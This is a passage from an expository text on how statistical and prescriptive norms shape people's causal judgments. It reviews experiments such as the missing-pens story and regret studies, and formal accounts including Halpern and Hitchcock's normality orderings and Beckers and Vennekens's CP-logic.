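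The children did better with the fans and balls, where they could see how one thing led to another. When both events were needed, 43% chose the unusual one, which is no different from guessing, but when either was enough, 94% chose the usual one. The difference between the rules was statistically significant. Ozdemir and Walker suggest that a visible mechanism helped the children imagine what would have happened otherwise, though they did not test this directly.

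Over half of the children first gave the correct answer, "both", and the experimenter then asked them to pick one. Adults may also think this way when a question allows it. In *Plural Causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) asked adults about combinations of events as well as single events. Ratings of a combination also depended on how probable its parts had been, and people did not simply combine their ratings of each part. Someone who gets a stomach ache after eating chocolate cake and blueberry pie might blame the pie alone if they eat cake every day and pie very rarely, but might blame both together if they rarely eat either.

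The adults' choices are also open to one doubt, because the less reliable stars had visible cracks and the experimenters described them as broken. Spinning was unusual for a cracked star, but a cracked star also did not work as a star was supposed to. Adults who chose it may have been responding to the damage as well as to how often it spun.

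## Whose habits, and which kind of norm, set the standard?

Undamaged stars usually spun, so whether it was unusual for a cracked star to spin depends on which stars one counts. The same problem arises in experiments about people, because an act can be usual for one person and rare for everyone else. An act can also be common but forbidden.

### Usual for whom?

A frequency is a share of some set of occasions, called the reference class. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, imagine a university where 90% of the philosophy professors almost never smoke during seminar breaks and the other 10% almost always do. Suppose the first group smokes on 5% of breaks and the second on 95%. Professors in the department then smoke on 14% of breaks on average (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), so smoking is unusual for the department but usual for the smokers. An act can also be common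 in a group but unusual for one member, as when someone who has always walked to work takes the bus that most colleagues take.

Sytsma and colleagues distinguish population-level norms, which concern what people usually do, from agent-level norms, which concern what a particular person usually does. Many experimenters use one or the other without saying which. For example, Mr. Jones's route along the shore was unusual for him, but the story does not mention how many other people drive home that way. Harold Kelley did separate the two in his questions about Rosa and the comedian, asking about other people's laughter in one and Rosa's own past in another.

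### The missing pens

To find out whether rules matter apart from frequency, researchers need a rule that people commonly break. The philosopher Julia Driver had suggested that people might pick out rule-breakers as causes only because breaking a rule is unusual. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested this in *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008).

In their story, the receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice, both groups usually take them, despite the receptionist's repeated reminders. One Monday morning, an assistant and a Professor Smith (a different person from the Professor Smith who wanted computers) each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left.

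Each participant rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that one person, either Professor Smith or the assistant, had caused the problem. *Cause and Norm* reports an average of 5.2 for Professor Smith and 2.8 for the assistant. Both had done what was typical of their group, so the gap is hard to explain by frequency.

The story gave both acts the same frequency, so it could not show whether frequency also matters. In 2009, Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby tried a version in which professors usually took pens but assistants rarely did. They expected the assistant's rating to rise, but it did not differ reliably from the one Knobe and Fraser had found. They then compared the ratings of Professor Smith in the two studies, found a significant difference, and concluded that frequency does affect causal judgments. An effect on the professor is consistent with supersession, which would lower his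 rating when the assistant's act was unusual. But Sytsma and colleagues point out that the evidence was weak, because one of the two studies had only 18 participants, the students came from different countries, and the significant comparison was not the one Roxborough and Cumby had planned.

### Other people's habits and one's own

Sytsma and colleagues then ran six studies with 1,675 participants in total. Some versions of the pen story described how often assistants and professors in general took pens, and others described how often the particular assistant and professor in the story did.

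| What varied | Participants | Effect on causal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The group's habits, with the rule stated | 151 | None found |
| The group's habits, with no rule | 183 | None found |
| The person's own habits, with the rule stated | 216 | Higher for a habitual pen-taker |
| The person's own habits, with no rule | 167 | Higher for a habitual pen-taker |
| The person's own habits, in a rewritten story | 198 | Higher for a habitual pen-taker |
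| Both, in a rewritten story | 760 | Higher for a habitual pen-taker; none found for the group's habits |

A person's own habits could even outweigh the rule. Participants rated the assistant, who habitually took pens with permission, as more of a cause than Professor Smith, who took one without permission but out of character.

This is the opposite of abnormal inflation, and Sytsma and colleagues had predicted it. They think people who call someone the cause of a bad outcome are mostly saying that person is responsible for it. "Everybody was doing it" is a poor excuse, so the group's habits should make little difference. But a habitual jaywalker seems more to blame for an accident than someone who jaywalks once, because the habit made an accident more likely in the long run. In the hitchhiker problem, too, people expected others to be more critical of the man with the risky habit.

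A simpler explanation is that readers may have assumed a habitual pen-taker took several pens before the receptionist ran out. Sytsma and colleagues removed the delay between the morning and the shortage from the story, and the effect remained. But readers could still have assumed that the same person had been running down the supply for weeks, which would make that person more of a cause regardless of anyone's views about responsibility.

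The result is also hard to reconcile with the committee experiment by Icard and colleagues, in which an approval counted as more of a cause when the committee almost never approved anything. That norm came from the committee's own record too, but it shifted the ratings in the opposite direction. The two stories differ in several ways. Professor Smith's new computers were a welcome outcome, while the shortage of pens was unwelcome. Also, each missing pen brings a shortage closer, but past approvals don't help bring about the next one.

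Results from a third story suggest that a person's habits do not always matter. A company's computer crashes if two people log in at once, so the company allows logins only from the ground floor. Lauren logs in there just as Jane logs in from the second floor, and the system crashes. People tend to name Jane as the cause. In a later experiment, ratings did not reliably depend on whether the logins were usual for the individual or for employees in general. The effect of habit in the pen story may therefore depend on the kind of harm that builds up through repetition.

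### One sense of "normal"?

In 2009, Hitchcock and Knobe speculated that people combine both kinds of norm into one judgment. Bear and Knobe later tested this directly in *Normality*. They asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. About a third of the participants estimated the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount, and a third gave a normal amount.

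| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Sugary drinks a week | 9.7 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| Lies told a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Students who cheat on an exam | 34.6% | 3.5% | 16.0% |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.8 | 4.0 | 18.5 |

The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities. If "normal" simply meant "average", the first and last columns would match. In a statistical model of the answers, the average had about twice the weight of the ideal. The doctor's lateness is one of the six exceptions. Three of the six were exceptions again in a larger repetition, so Bear and Knobe doubt that the normal amount is just a weighted mixture of the average and the ideal.

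These answers could reflect a quirk of the word "normal", so Bear and Knobe also tested for the pattern without using the word. They asked 101 people whether various amounts were large or small and worked out where "large" began. For television this was 3.83 hours, slightly below the estimated average of 4, but across all the quantities the ideal had very little influence on this measure. The ideal mattered more when people judged how good an example something was of its kind. A sweet 70-year-old who knits and tells stories seemed a better example of a grandmother than one who sometimes gets grumpy and wants to be alone, although participants considered the grumpy one more average.

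Bear and Knobe's last experiments tested cause and effect with an invented hunting tool called a stagnar. Participants saw 100 stagnars of different lengths for a second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each one hunted. The researchers varied both the average length and the ideal length, which earned an A. When participants then adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, both lengths influenced their answers. When other participants adjusted it to show an average stagnar, their answers did not shift towards the ideal length and, if anything, moved slightly away from it. So the participants asked for a normal stagnar had probably not just misremembered the average.

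This is good evidence that ideals affect what people regard as normal. It is only indirect evidence about how people select causes, because none of the participants made causal judgments. If people used this one sense of normality to select causes, a pen-taker should have seemed less of a cause when everyone in the group took pens, but Sytsma and colleagues found no such effect.

### Three kinds of normality in regret

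In *Norm theory and the action-effect*, a paper on regret, Feldman and Albarracín (2016) divided normality differently, into a person's past behaviour, what others expect in that role or situation, and the norms of the wider society. They adapted the story of Mr. George, who switched shares, and Mr. Paul, who did not. In their first experiment, with 76 participants, both men worked for an investment firm. When the firm favoured caution, 88% thought George would feel more regret. This fell to 72% when the story mentioned no preference and to 56% when the firm favoured action.

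In *What is normal?*, Feldman then compared all three kinds of norm in a preregistered experiment with 403 participants. In the story, two football coaches prepare for a match. John replaces three players, David keeps his team as it was, and both teams lose 3–0. Feldman varied whether people in the coaches' society were active or passive, whether the coaches had tended to make changes in the past, and whether they had lost or won their previous match, since a loss creates an expectation that a coach will change something.

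Each factor affected which coach participants thought would feel more regret. The effect was largest for past behaviour (d = 0.75), followed by society's norms (0.63) and expectations (0.39). Across all four of Feldman's experiments, the averages were closer together, at 0.65 for past behaviour, 0.75 for society's norms and 0.59 for expectations. When all three factors favoured making changes, participants clearly expected David to regret doing nothing, which reverses the usual finding that people expect more regret after action than after inaction.

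The factors hardly interacted, so their effects roughly added up. Feldman takes this as support for three distinct kinds of normality. But the result is also consistent with a single overall sense of normality, because people could form one by adding up three separate pieces of information.

Feldman's societies also differed in what people valued, as well as in how often they acted. Participants read that most people in the active society were proactive and strongly valued action. This combination could explain why a society's norms affected regret here, while a group's habits had no detectable effect on causal ratings in the pen story. It could also be that regret and causal judgments follow different standards.

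### Is it really about blame?

The pen story seems to show that breaking a rule makes an act seem more of a cause. The psychologist Mark Alicke suggests instead that people want to blame someone who has behaved badly, and exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame. In 1992, Alicke found that causal judgments depended on whether a person's motives were socially desirable.

In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe surveyed 3,422 people to try to separate blame from rule-breaking. In one story, an intern needs signatures from a pharmacist and a doctor before giving a patient a drug. Hospital policy forbids using the drug for this condition because it can have dangerous side effects, but the doctor signs anyway. The patient recovers at once, with no side effects. In another, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black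 wire is supposed to touch it, but one day both do.

| Candidate cause | Broke a norm | Kept to it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature (doctor or pharmacist) | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Wire (red or black) | 4.9 | 2.7 |

Nobody can be blamed for a patient's recovery, and it makes no sense to blame a wire, yet the norm-breaking event got the higher rating in both stories. The doctor's 3.9 is still slightly below the middle of the seven-point scale, so participants did not generally agree that the doctor's decision had caused the recovery. The 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy showed the same pattern. (The article gives them the same averages, 5.3 and 3.5, for both stories. This is probably a copying error in the drug story, where the test statistic is far too small for such a gap.)

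Later results complicate the explanation of the drug case. *Reversing the Norm Effect on Causal Attributions* (Schwenkler and Sytsma 2020) reports several experiments with good outcomes in which participants rated the person who followed the norm as more of a cause than the person who broke it. An explanation based only on abnormality predicts a higher rating for the person who broke the norm, whether the outcome is good or bad. The reversal makes more sense if people use causal language to give credit as well as blame, and are reluctant to credit someone who broke a norm.

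### Accountability and responsibility

Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann (2016) attribute the effect of rules to an ambiguity in the question researchers ask. "Did Professor Smith cause the problem?" can mean "Did his act contribute to it?" or "Is he accountable for it?" Participants who read it the second way will consider whether he broke a rule, whether he knew about the rule, and whether he acted intentionally. On this account, their idea of causal contribution could be purely descriptive, and rules would matter only because they read the question as being about accountability. Hitchcock and Knobe think the answers they got from philosophers make this confusion less likely, though philosophers can also read an ambiguous question in its everyday sense.

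Sytsma and colleagues go further and think the ordinary concept of causing is partly about responsibility, at least when people apply it to one another, so participants who answer this way have not misunderstood anything. Large collections of English texts give some support to this view, since writers seem to use "cause" most often to hold a person responsible for something bad.

In a later experiment with the pen story, participants rated responsibility directly, and their ratings did not differ significantly from earlier ratings of causation. The group's habits again made no reliable difference. In the versions about individual habits, whether Professor Smith was a habitual pen-taker explained about 14% of the variation in his responsibility ratings, and whether he had permission explained about 7%. The responsibility view predicts this match between responsibility and causation ratings,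 but the match would also arise if people first judged who caused the problem and then held that person responsible.

Alicke's explanation and the responsibility view are hard to tell apart because both link causes to wrongdoing. Güver and Kneer, in *Causation, Foreseeability, and Norms*, point out that if blame biases causal judgment, features that have little to do with a person's responsibility should also affect that judgment, which the responsibility view does not predict. In five preregistered experiments with 2,688 participants, people gave a larger causal role to someone who had broken a silly rule, or a rule unrelated to the harm, and differences in whether the harm was foreseeable did not explain the effect. Breaking a pointless rule should not make anyone more responsible for an unrelated harm, so this result favours the bias explanation.

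### When nobody has broken a rule

Sytsma (2021) notes in *The Responsibility Account* that these explanations differ in the range of norms and judgments they are meant to cover. Purely statistical effects are the hardest case for explanations based on blame, accountability or responsibility. Joe did nothing wrong by drawing a green ball from a box, whether green balls were scarce or plentiful, and Gerstenberg and Icard's animations of balls included no people. Yet rarity affected causal judgments in both experiments.

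Defenders of the responsibility view can reply that people often treat objects somewhat like agents, and that a part that behaves unusually may be failing to do what its designer intended. This explains the red wire fairly well and could explain some of the adults' choices of cracked stars. It does not explain the green ball, which has no intended function, or why rarity lowers an event's rating when either event alone would have been enough to produce the outcome.

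An explanation based on imagined alternatives does not have this problem, because people can imagine a different ball as easily as a more honest professor. The psychologists Jonathan Kominsky and Jonathan Phillips apply it to both kinds of norm, whose effects they think are "best explained by changes in the relevance of counterfactual possibilities", in a passage quoted in *Cause and Burn*. The explanation is weaker on the evidence about people. Sytsma (2019), in *Structure and Norms*, reports that when researchers change the causal structure or add a comparison case without norms, people's ratings differ from what it predicts and fit rival explanations better. The habitual pen-takers are also a problem for it, because their usual behaviour should have made alternatives harder to imagine.

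A single explanation may therefore not fit every case. Imagined alternatives could explain why rarity affects causal judgments about balls, dice and coins. When a person may have done wrong, judgments of responsibility could also strengthen or counteract those effects.

Jonathan Livengood, Sytsma and Rose draw a more radical conclusion in *Following the FAD*. They compared people's judgments about variations on a simple story with three theories of causation based on structural equations, and found that none matched. They propose that the two theories that include normality should disregard what is typical and consider only rules about what people should do. That may suit stories about employees and company policies, but the revised theories would not explain why a green ball seems more of a cause when green balls are rare.

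## How can a ranking of normal worlds be added to a causal model?

Structural equations determine what would have happened under any change, but they don't represent how usual or proper an event was. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore add a normality ordering, which ranks possible worlds by how normal they are. The equations still determine what would have happened if Mr. Jones had taken his usual road, and the ordering affects only whether that alternative counts when someone asks for causes.

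One approach adds a ranking of normal worlds to a definition of actual cause that Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl. An actual cause is a particular event that caused a particular outcome, such as the match that started this fire, rather than a general tendency, such as matches causing fires.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

In the dry forest, lightning and a dropped match would each have started the fire alone, so neither passes the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl apply the test in a situation that may differ from the actual one, such as one without the match. Most of their definition limits which situations one may use.

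In the 2005 version, which Halpern and Hitchcock use, a candidate cause X = x is an actual cause of an outcome E if it meets three conditions.

- AC1: X = x and E both happened.
- AC2: One can split the variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and find a different value x′ for X and values w for the variables in W, such that (a) setting X to x′ and W to w prevents E, and (b) setting X back to x brings E about, even if only some of the variables in W take the values w, and even if some of those in Z return to their actual values.
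- AC3: X = x contains nothing superfluous. A cause may combine several events, but no smaller part of the combination may meet AC1 and AC2.

In symbols, with an intervention in square brackets and ¬ for "not", the two parts of AC2 are

(a) [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬E

(b) [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] E, for every part W′ of W and every part Z′ of Z,

where z* stands for the actual values.

To show that lightning was a cause in the dry forest, we put the match in W and set it to 0. Condition (a) holds because there is then no fire without lightning, and (b) holds because there is a fire with lightning whether or not the match drops. The same argument works for the match. AC3 rules out causes such as "dropping a match and sneezing".

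Part (b) matters when one cause produces the effect before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. To distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, the model must include variables for whether each child throws and whether each rock hits the bottle. Suzy's throw is a cause because, if Billy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks only if she does.

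To argue in the same way that Billy's throw is a cause, we would have to suppose that Suzy doesn't throw. But (b) requires the bottle to break even when we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit it. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle doesn't break, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

Halpern and Pearl had published a looser version in 2001 and tightened (b) after a counterexample. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed the definition again so that one may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause, because one can hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit. In the dry forest, however, the lightning and the match are a cause only together, and each is part of that cause.

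Halpern also proves that any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions, so the differences between them don't affect a case like Mr. Jones's accident, in which each event was necessary.

### The antidote that nobody needed

Hitchcock published the following example in 2007, adapting one by the philosopher Eric Hiddleston. An assassin plans to poison a victim's coffee but decides against it. A bodyguard adds an antidote that would have neutralised the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives.

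Let N = 1 if the assassin leaves the poison out, A = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and V = 1 if the victim survives. The coffee example then has the same equation as the dry forest example.

| | Dry forest | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| First event | Lightning strikes (L = 1) | No poison goes in (N = 1) |
| Second event | The match drops (M = 1) | The antidote goes in (A = 1) |
| Outcome | The forest burns (F = 1) | The victim survives (V = 1) |
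| Equation | F = max(L, M) | V = max(N, A) |

Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of survival because survival would have depended on it if the assassin had used the poison. Halpern and Hitchcock expect most people to disagree, though the same people would accept the match as a cause of the fire. The two cases have the same structure, so no definition that uses only the equations can separate them, yet they seem to need different answers. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism.

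The example can be handled without normality, so it is not decisive. One way is to add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. It neutralised none, so the antidote does not count as a cause, for the same reason that Billy's throw does not. Halpern and Hitchcock call this solution "arguably preferable". Another way is to use the 2015 definition, under which the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison.

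A second story makes a better case for adding normality. Two bodyguards want to look as though they have foiled a poisoning. The first adds the antidote, and the second adds poison only after seeing that the antidote is in. If one holds the poison fixed and removes the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of survival under all three versions. Yet many people would say it wasn't a cause, since there would have been no poison without it. The antidote counts as a cause because of a situation in which the second bodyguard poisons an unprotected man, contrary to the plan. A theory with a normality ordering can exclude that situation as too abnormal.

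### Ranking worlds with numbers

In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) gives each possible world a rank, which is a whole number or infinity. A world here is a list of values for the variables, and it need not obey the model's equations. A world of rank 0 is reasonably likely, one of rank 1 is somewhat likely, and one of rank 2 is quite unlikely.

A witness world is one in which someone changes the candidate cause and the outcome fails to occur. Halpern keeps the earlier definition but adds a requirement to AC2(a). If κ stands for rank,

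κ(witness world) ≤ κ(actual world).

The alternative must be at least as normal as what happened. Halpern presents this as formalizing Kahneman and Miller's observation that people more readily undo exceptions than routines. He considered requiring the alternative to be strictly more normal, but then nobody's vote would be a cause of a 6–5 election result if all voting patterns were equally normal.

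The ranks work well for omissions. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors and assigns a patient to the first, who forgets to treat him, so he is still ill the next day. Treatment by any of the 100 would have cured him.

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor has the patient, and none treats him | 0 |
| One doctor has the patient and treats him | 1 |
| One doctor has the patient, and nobody treats him | 2 |
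| One doctor has the patient, and a different doctor treats him | 3 |

The actual world has rank 2. The witness for the first doctor, in which that doctor treats the patient, has rank 1, so the first doctor's omission is a cause. The witness for any other doctor has rank 3, so the other 99 omissions are not causes. The same approach would count the gardener's neglect of the flowers as a cause, but not the Queen's.

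Halpern's ranks do not stop the antidote from counting as a cause, although he concludes that they do. He gives rank 0 to the world with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to worlds with one of them and rank 2 to worlds with both. The actual world contains only the antidote and the witness world contains only the poison, so both have rank 1. The requirement allows ties, so the antidote still counts as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock use the same ranks and draw the same conclusion in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*. Giving the world with only the poison a higher rank than the world with only the antidote would solve the problem, but this requires a further assumption about how the two compare.

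### Worlds that nobody can compare

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock replace numerical ranks with a partial ordering. They write s ≽ t when world s is at least as normal as world t. Two worlds with numerical ranks must either tie or differ in rank, but a partial ordering also allows them to be incomparable, which is not the same as being equally normal.

Halpern and Hitchcock compare two worlds by how typical each variable's value is. One world is more normal than another if at least one variable takes a more typical value in it and none takes a less typical value. If each world is more typical in some respect, the two are incomparable, unless there is a special reason to rank them. A witness world has to be at least as normal as the actual world, so an incomparable one doesn't qualify.

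In the antidote case, people typically put neither poison nor antidote in coffee. The witness world is more typical than the actual one because it has no antidote, but less typical because it has poison. The two worlds are incomparable, so the antidote is not a cause. The assassin's change of heart has the same witness world, so it isn't a cause either. Halpern and Hitchcock do not find that especially counterintuitive.

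The ordering also makes causation a matter of degree. A candidate cause may have several witness worlds, and Halpern and Hitchcock grade it by the most normal one. They expect people to be more willing to call a candidate a cause when that world is more normal than the most normal witnesses for its rivals. In the barn fire, the witness for the match is a quite ordinary world with oxygen and no lit match. The witness for the oxygen is a world where the barn has no oxygen, which is far less normal than what happened, so people should name the match. In Hart and Honoré's laboratory, where staff normally keep oxygen out, a world without oxygen is normal and the oxygen can be a cause.

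### The unwatered flowers

Philosophers disagree about whether omissions are causes even when they agree about all the counterfactuals. Suppose the weather is hot, a neighbour doesn't water a holidaymaker's flowers, and the flowers die. Let H = 1 if the weather is hot, W = 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers and D = 1 if they die. The equation is

D = H × (1 − W).

The witness for the heat is a world with cool weather and no watering, and the witness for the neighbour's omission is a world with hot weather and watering. The flowers live in both. Halpern and Hitchcock represent four positions by changing only the ordering.

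| Position | Ordering |
|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes (Helen Beebee, Michael Moore) | Cool weather is more normal than the actual world, which is more normal than watering |
| Omissions are causes of a secondary kind (Phil Dowe, Ned Hall) | Cool weather is more normal than watering, which is at least as normal as the actual world |
| Omissions are full causes (David Lewis, Jonathan Schaffer) | Cool weather and watering are about equally normal, and both are at least as normal as the actual world |
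| It depends on what the neighbour should have done (Sarah McGrath) | Watering is at least as normal as the actual world only if there was a duty or expectation to water |

On the third position, every neighbour's omission is a cause, including those of neighbours whom nobody had asked. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that its defenders might see a smaller gap in normality between the two witnesses than defenders of the second position do. But an ordering can't represent the size of that gap. It can rank one world above the other or make them equal, but it can't show how much more normal one is.

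The example shows that the method is flexible but doesn't show that it is right. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeller could make any causal claim false by ranking the actual world above every witness. They reply that a modeller has to defend the ordering, as a lawyer would. If a seat belt breaks in a crash, for instance, a legal standard for seat belts gives both sides a reason to call its strength normal or abnormal. To test the theory, researchers have to fix the ordering on such grounds before looking at people's answers.

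### A model of Mr. Jones's accident

Halpern and Hitchcock cite Mr. Jones's accident as an example of a statistical norm but don't model it. Their method applies to it easily. In the route version of the story, the crash needed four things. Mr. Jones took the shore road (R = 1), left at his regular time (T = 1) and braked at the amber light (B = 1), and the truck charged into the intersection (S = 1). If C = 1 stands for the crash, then

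C = min(R, T, B, S).

Changing any one of the four to 0 prevents the crash, so without an ordering all four are causes on an equal footing.

The story supplies most of the typical values. Mr. Jones usually takes another road, so R = 0 is typical. He usually leaves at his regular time, so T = 1 is typical. Trucks rarely charge into intersections, so S = 0 is typical. He usually brakes at amber lights, so B = 1 is typical for him, though not for most drivers.

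How to rank the crash itself is less obvious. Halpern and Hitchcock assume that a variable typically obeys its equation unless there is a reason to think otherwise. There is a crash in the actual world, where all four conditions hold, and no crash in any witness world, where one condition is missing. Both outcomes follow the equation, so the crash variable behaves typically in all five worlds and doesn't affect the comparison. A world in which all four conditions held and Mr. Jones drove home unharmed would be abnormal. One could instead treat C = 0 as typical because crashes are rare, and every witness world would then count as more normal for that reason.

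Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, give a practical reason for deriving much of the ranking from the equations. This model has five variables with two values each, so it has 32 possible worlds, which can be put in strict order in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. Nobody could plausibly remember an arbitrary ordering of that size. But a person who knows the equations and what is typical for each of the four conditions can work out the ordering and has to remember only the exceptions.

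The table compares each witness world with the actual one. The last column shows how many students in Kahneman and Tversky's route version made that change in their first "If only..." thought, out of 65 answers.

| Change | Witness compared with the actual world | A cause? | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| He takes his usual road (R = 0) | More normal | Yes | 33 |
| He leaves at another time (T = 0) | Less normal | No | 2 |
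| He drives through the amber light (B = 0) | Less normal by his own habit, more normal by most drivers' | Depends on whose habit | 14 |
| The truck doesn't charge (S = 0) | More normal | Yes | 13 |

If the absence of a crash counted as typical in itself, the world with a different departure time would be more typical than the actual world in one respect and less typical in another. The two worlds would be incomparable, so the departure time would still not be a cause. But if the ranking were numerical and counted atypical values, the two worlds would tie, and the departure time would become a cause.

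### How well the model fits the students' answers

A mismatch between the students' answers and the model does not refute the model, because the answers are about undoing and the model is about causes. The comparison is still fair, because Halpern and Hitchcock support their requirement with Kahneman and Miller's observation about undoing.

The model matches the direction of the students' answers in both versions. In the route version, the route is a cause under the model but the departure time is not, and students changed the route far more often. In the time version, the typical values are reversed, so only the departure time is a cause. Students changed it more often than the route, but by a smaller margin.

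The model does not explain why far more students changed the route than removed the truck driver. The witness for the route has a more typical road and the witness for the driver has a more typical truck, but neither is more normal overall, so the model cannot rank the two causes. It also has no counterpart to Kahneman and Tversky's focus rule, which says that people change something about the person they are concerned with.

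A modeller could add a direct comparison between the two. Halpern and Hitchcock do this in a legal example, where Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. They treat malice as less typical than negligence, and negligence as less typical than carelessness. Anne's negligence is then a better cause than Bob's act if he was careless, but a worse one if he was malicious. By similar reasoning, a drugged teenager speeding into an intersection is less typical than a scenic drive home, which makes the driver a better cause than the route. This agrees with the Dublin students' causal ratings. But people more often undo the route than the driver, so no single ordering of these worlds can fit both judgments.

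The braking is harder to model. If Mr. Jones's own habit sets the norm, his stop at the amber light is not a cause, yet participants undid it in 33 of the 127 answers across the two versions. The stop is a cause if most drivers' habits set the norm, but the model would then use his own habits for the route and departure time and other people's for the braking, and the theory has no rule for when to switch.

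If the model included a variable for the exact moment at which Mr. Jones reached the intersection, no moment would be more typical than another, so a world in which he arrived two seconds earlier would be as normal as the actual one. Because the requirement allows ties, his arrival at that moment would be a cause, yet no student undid the accident by changing his arrival time. Halpern allowed ties so that each vote in a close election could count as a cause, but allowing them also permits the horizontal changes that people don't make when they undo an accident.

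Kahneman and Miller described only a tendency. The theory turns it into a cut-off, so the stop at the light either qualifies or doesn't. A modeller could drop the cut-off and give less weight to less normal witnesses.

### Probabilities and separate norms

Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, use probabilities for how often things happen and a separate set of norms for what ought to happen. They object that under Halpern and Hitchcock's requirement a typical event is never a cause, and that one ordering has to represent both kinds of norm, although Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish them in discussion.

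A model in CP-logic (causal probabilistic logic) is a list of causal laws, each of which gives the probability of an effect under certain conditions. For the story of the missing pens, Beckers and Vennekens suppose that the professor takes a pen with probability 0.7 and the assistant with probability 0.8, and that no pens are left if both take one. The chance of a shortage is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

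A norm is a second probability attached to a law, and it specifies how often the effect should occur. Professors should not take pens, so the law for whether the professor takes one gets a norm close to 0. The norm affects how abnormal the act was, but not what the model predicts.

Beckers and Vennekens measure how strongly an event C caused an outcome E by multiplying two numbers:

strength = P*(not E | do(not C)) × P(not C).

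The first factor is the probability that the outcome E would not have occurred if an intervention had prevented C. The star means that some chance events keep their actual results, roughly those that had to turn out as they did for C and E both to happen. The second factor is the probability that C would not happen. Where there is a norm, it replaces the ordinary probability in both factors. C is a cause if their product is above 0.

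In the pen story, preventing either act would certainly have left a pen, so the first factor is 1 for both people. If the norm for the professor is 0.05, the professor's strength is 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Without the norm, it would be 0.3. The assistant broke no rule and has a strength of 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The large gap that Knobe and Fraser found between the two ratings therefore comes from the rule, as they intended.

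Beckers and Vennekens use a dice contest to show a problem with a cut-off. You win a car if a ten-sided die lands on 1. If it doesn't, you get 100 more throws and win only if none of them lands on 1. Your first throw is a 1, so you win, and that throw is obviously a cause of your winning. But in every world where you miss on the first throw and lose the car, a later throw lands on 1, which is just as atypical. No such world is at least as normal as the actual one, so under Halpern and Hitchcock's requirement the first throw is not a cause.

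In the formula, the chance of losing without that first success is almost 1 and the chance of not throwing a 1 is 0.9, so the strength is about 0.9. If any number up to 6 wins on the first throw, success has a probability of 0.6 and becomes typical. The strength then falls to about 0.4, but the throw is still a cause.

Grading a cause by its single best witness would also be misleading in this contest. The most probable way to lose, missing at first and then throwing a 1 straight away, has a probability of only 0.09, so the first throw would look like a minor cause, although you would almost certainly have lost without it. The formula instead adds up the probabilities of all the ways of losing.

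Suppose that Mr. Jones takes the shore road on 5% of his drives home, leaves at his regular time on 80% and brakes at 90% of amber lights, and that a truck charges into the intersection once in a thousand times. All four events were necessary, so the first factor is 1 for each. The strengths are 0.95 for the route, 0.2 for the departure time, 0.1 for the braking and 0.999 for the truck. The braking, which previously did not count as a cause, is now a weak one. It still ranks below the departure time, although more students undid the braking. Using probabilities removes the need for a cut-off, but we still have to decide whose habits to count.

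### The ratings of coins and balls

When two events were each necessary, both methods give a higher grade to a rare event, as people do. They differ on supersession, the lower rating that people give one necessary event when the other was unlikely. Halpern and Hitchcock's account can explain supersession because they expect people to compare candidate causes. When the dice were unlikely to succeed in Alex's game, a world in which they failed was very normal, so the dice were a better cause than the coin. Beckers and Vennekens's formula predicts no supersession, because when both events were necessary, the probability of one doesn't affect the strength of the other. The coin gets a strength of 1 × 0.5 whether or not the dice were likely to succeed.

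Neither method predicts abnormal deflation, in which people rate a rare event as less of a cause when either of two events would have been enough for the outcome. On Halpern and Hitchcock's account, the two events have the same witness world, in which neither happens, so they always get the same grade.

Beckers and Vennekens's formula also gives the two events equal strength, (1 − p) × (1 − q), where p and q are their probabilities. An event's strength therefore falls as the event becomes more common, which is the opposite of abnormal deflation.

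## Can imagined samples explain why rarity matters?

A ranking of normal worlds can explain why a rare event seems more of a cause when it was necessary, but not why it seems less of one when something else would have been enough. Newer models aim to explain both by assuming that people imagine many alternatives to what happened and notice how far the outcome depends on an event across all of them. Icard and Knobe (2016) proposed in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* that people draw these alternatives at random but weighted by normality, so usual and proper things come up more often than unusual or improper ones.

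### Replaying the game

Suppose someone tries to decide whether drawing a green ball caused Joe to win a dollar in the two-box game by imagining the round many times. In the simplest version, the imagined rounds follow the real odds. If 10% of the balls in the left box are green, Joe draws a green ball in 10% of the imagined rounds, and the rules of the game determine whether he wins.

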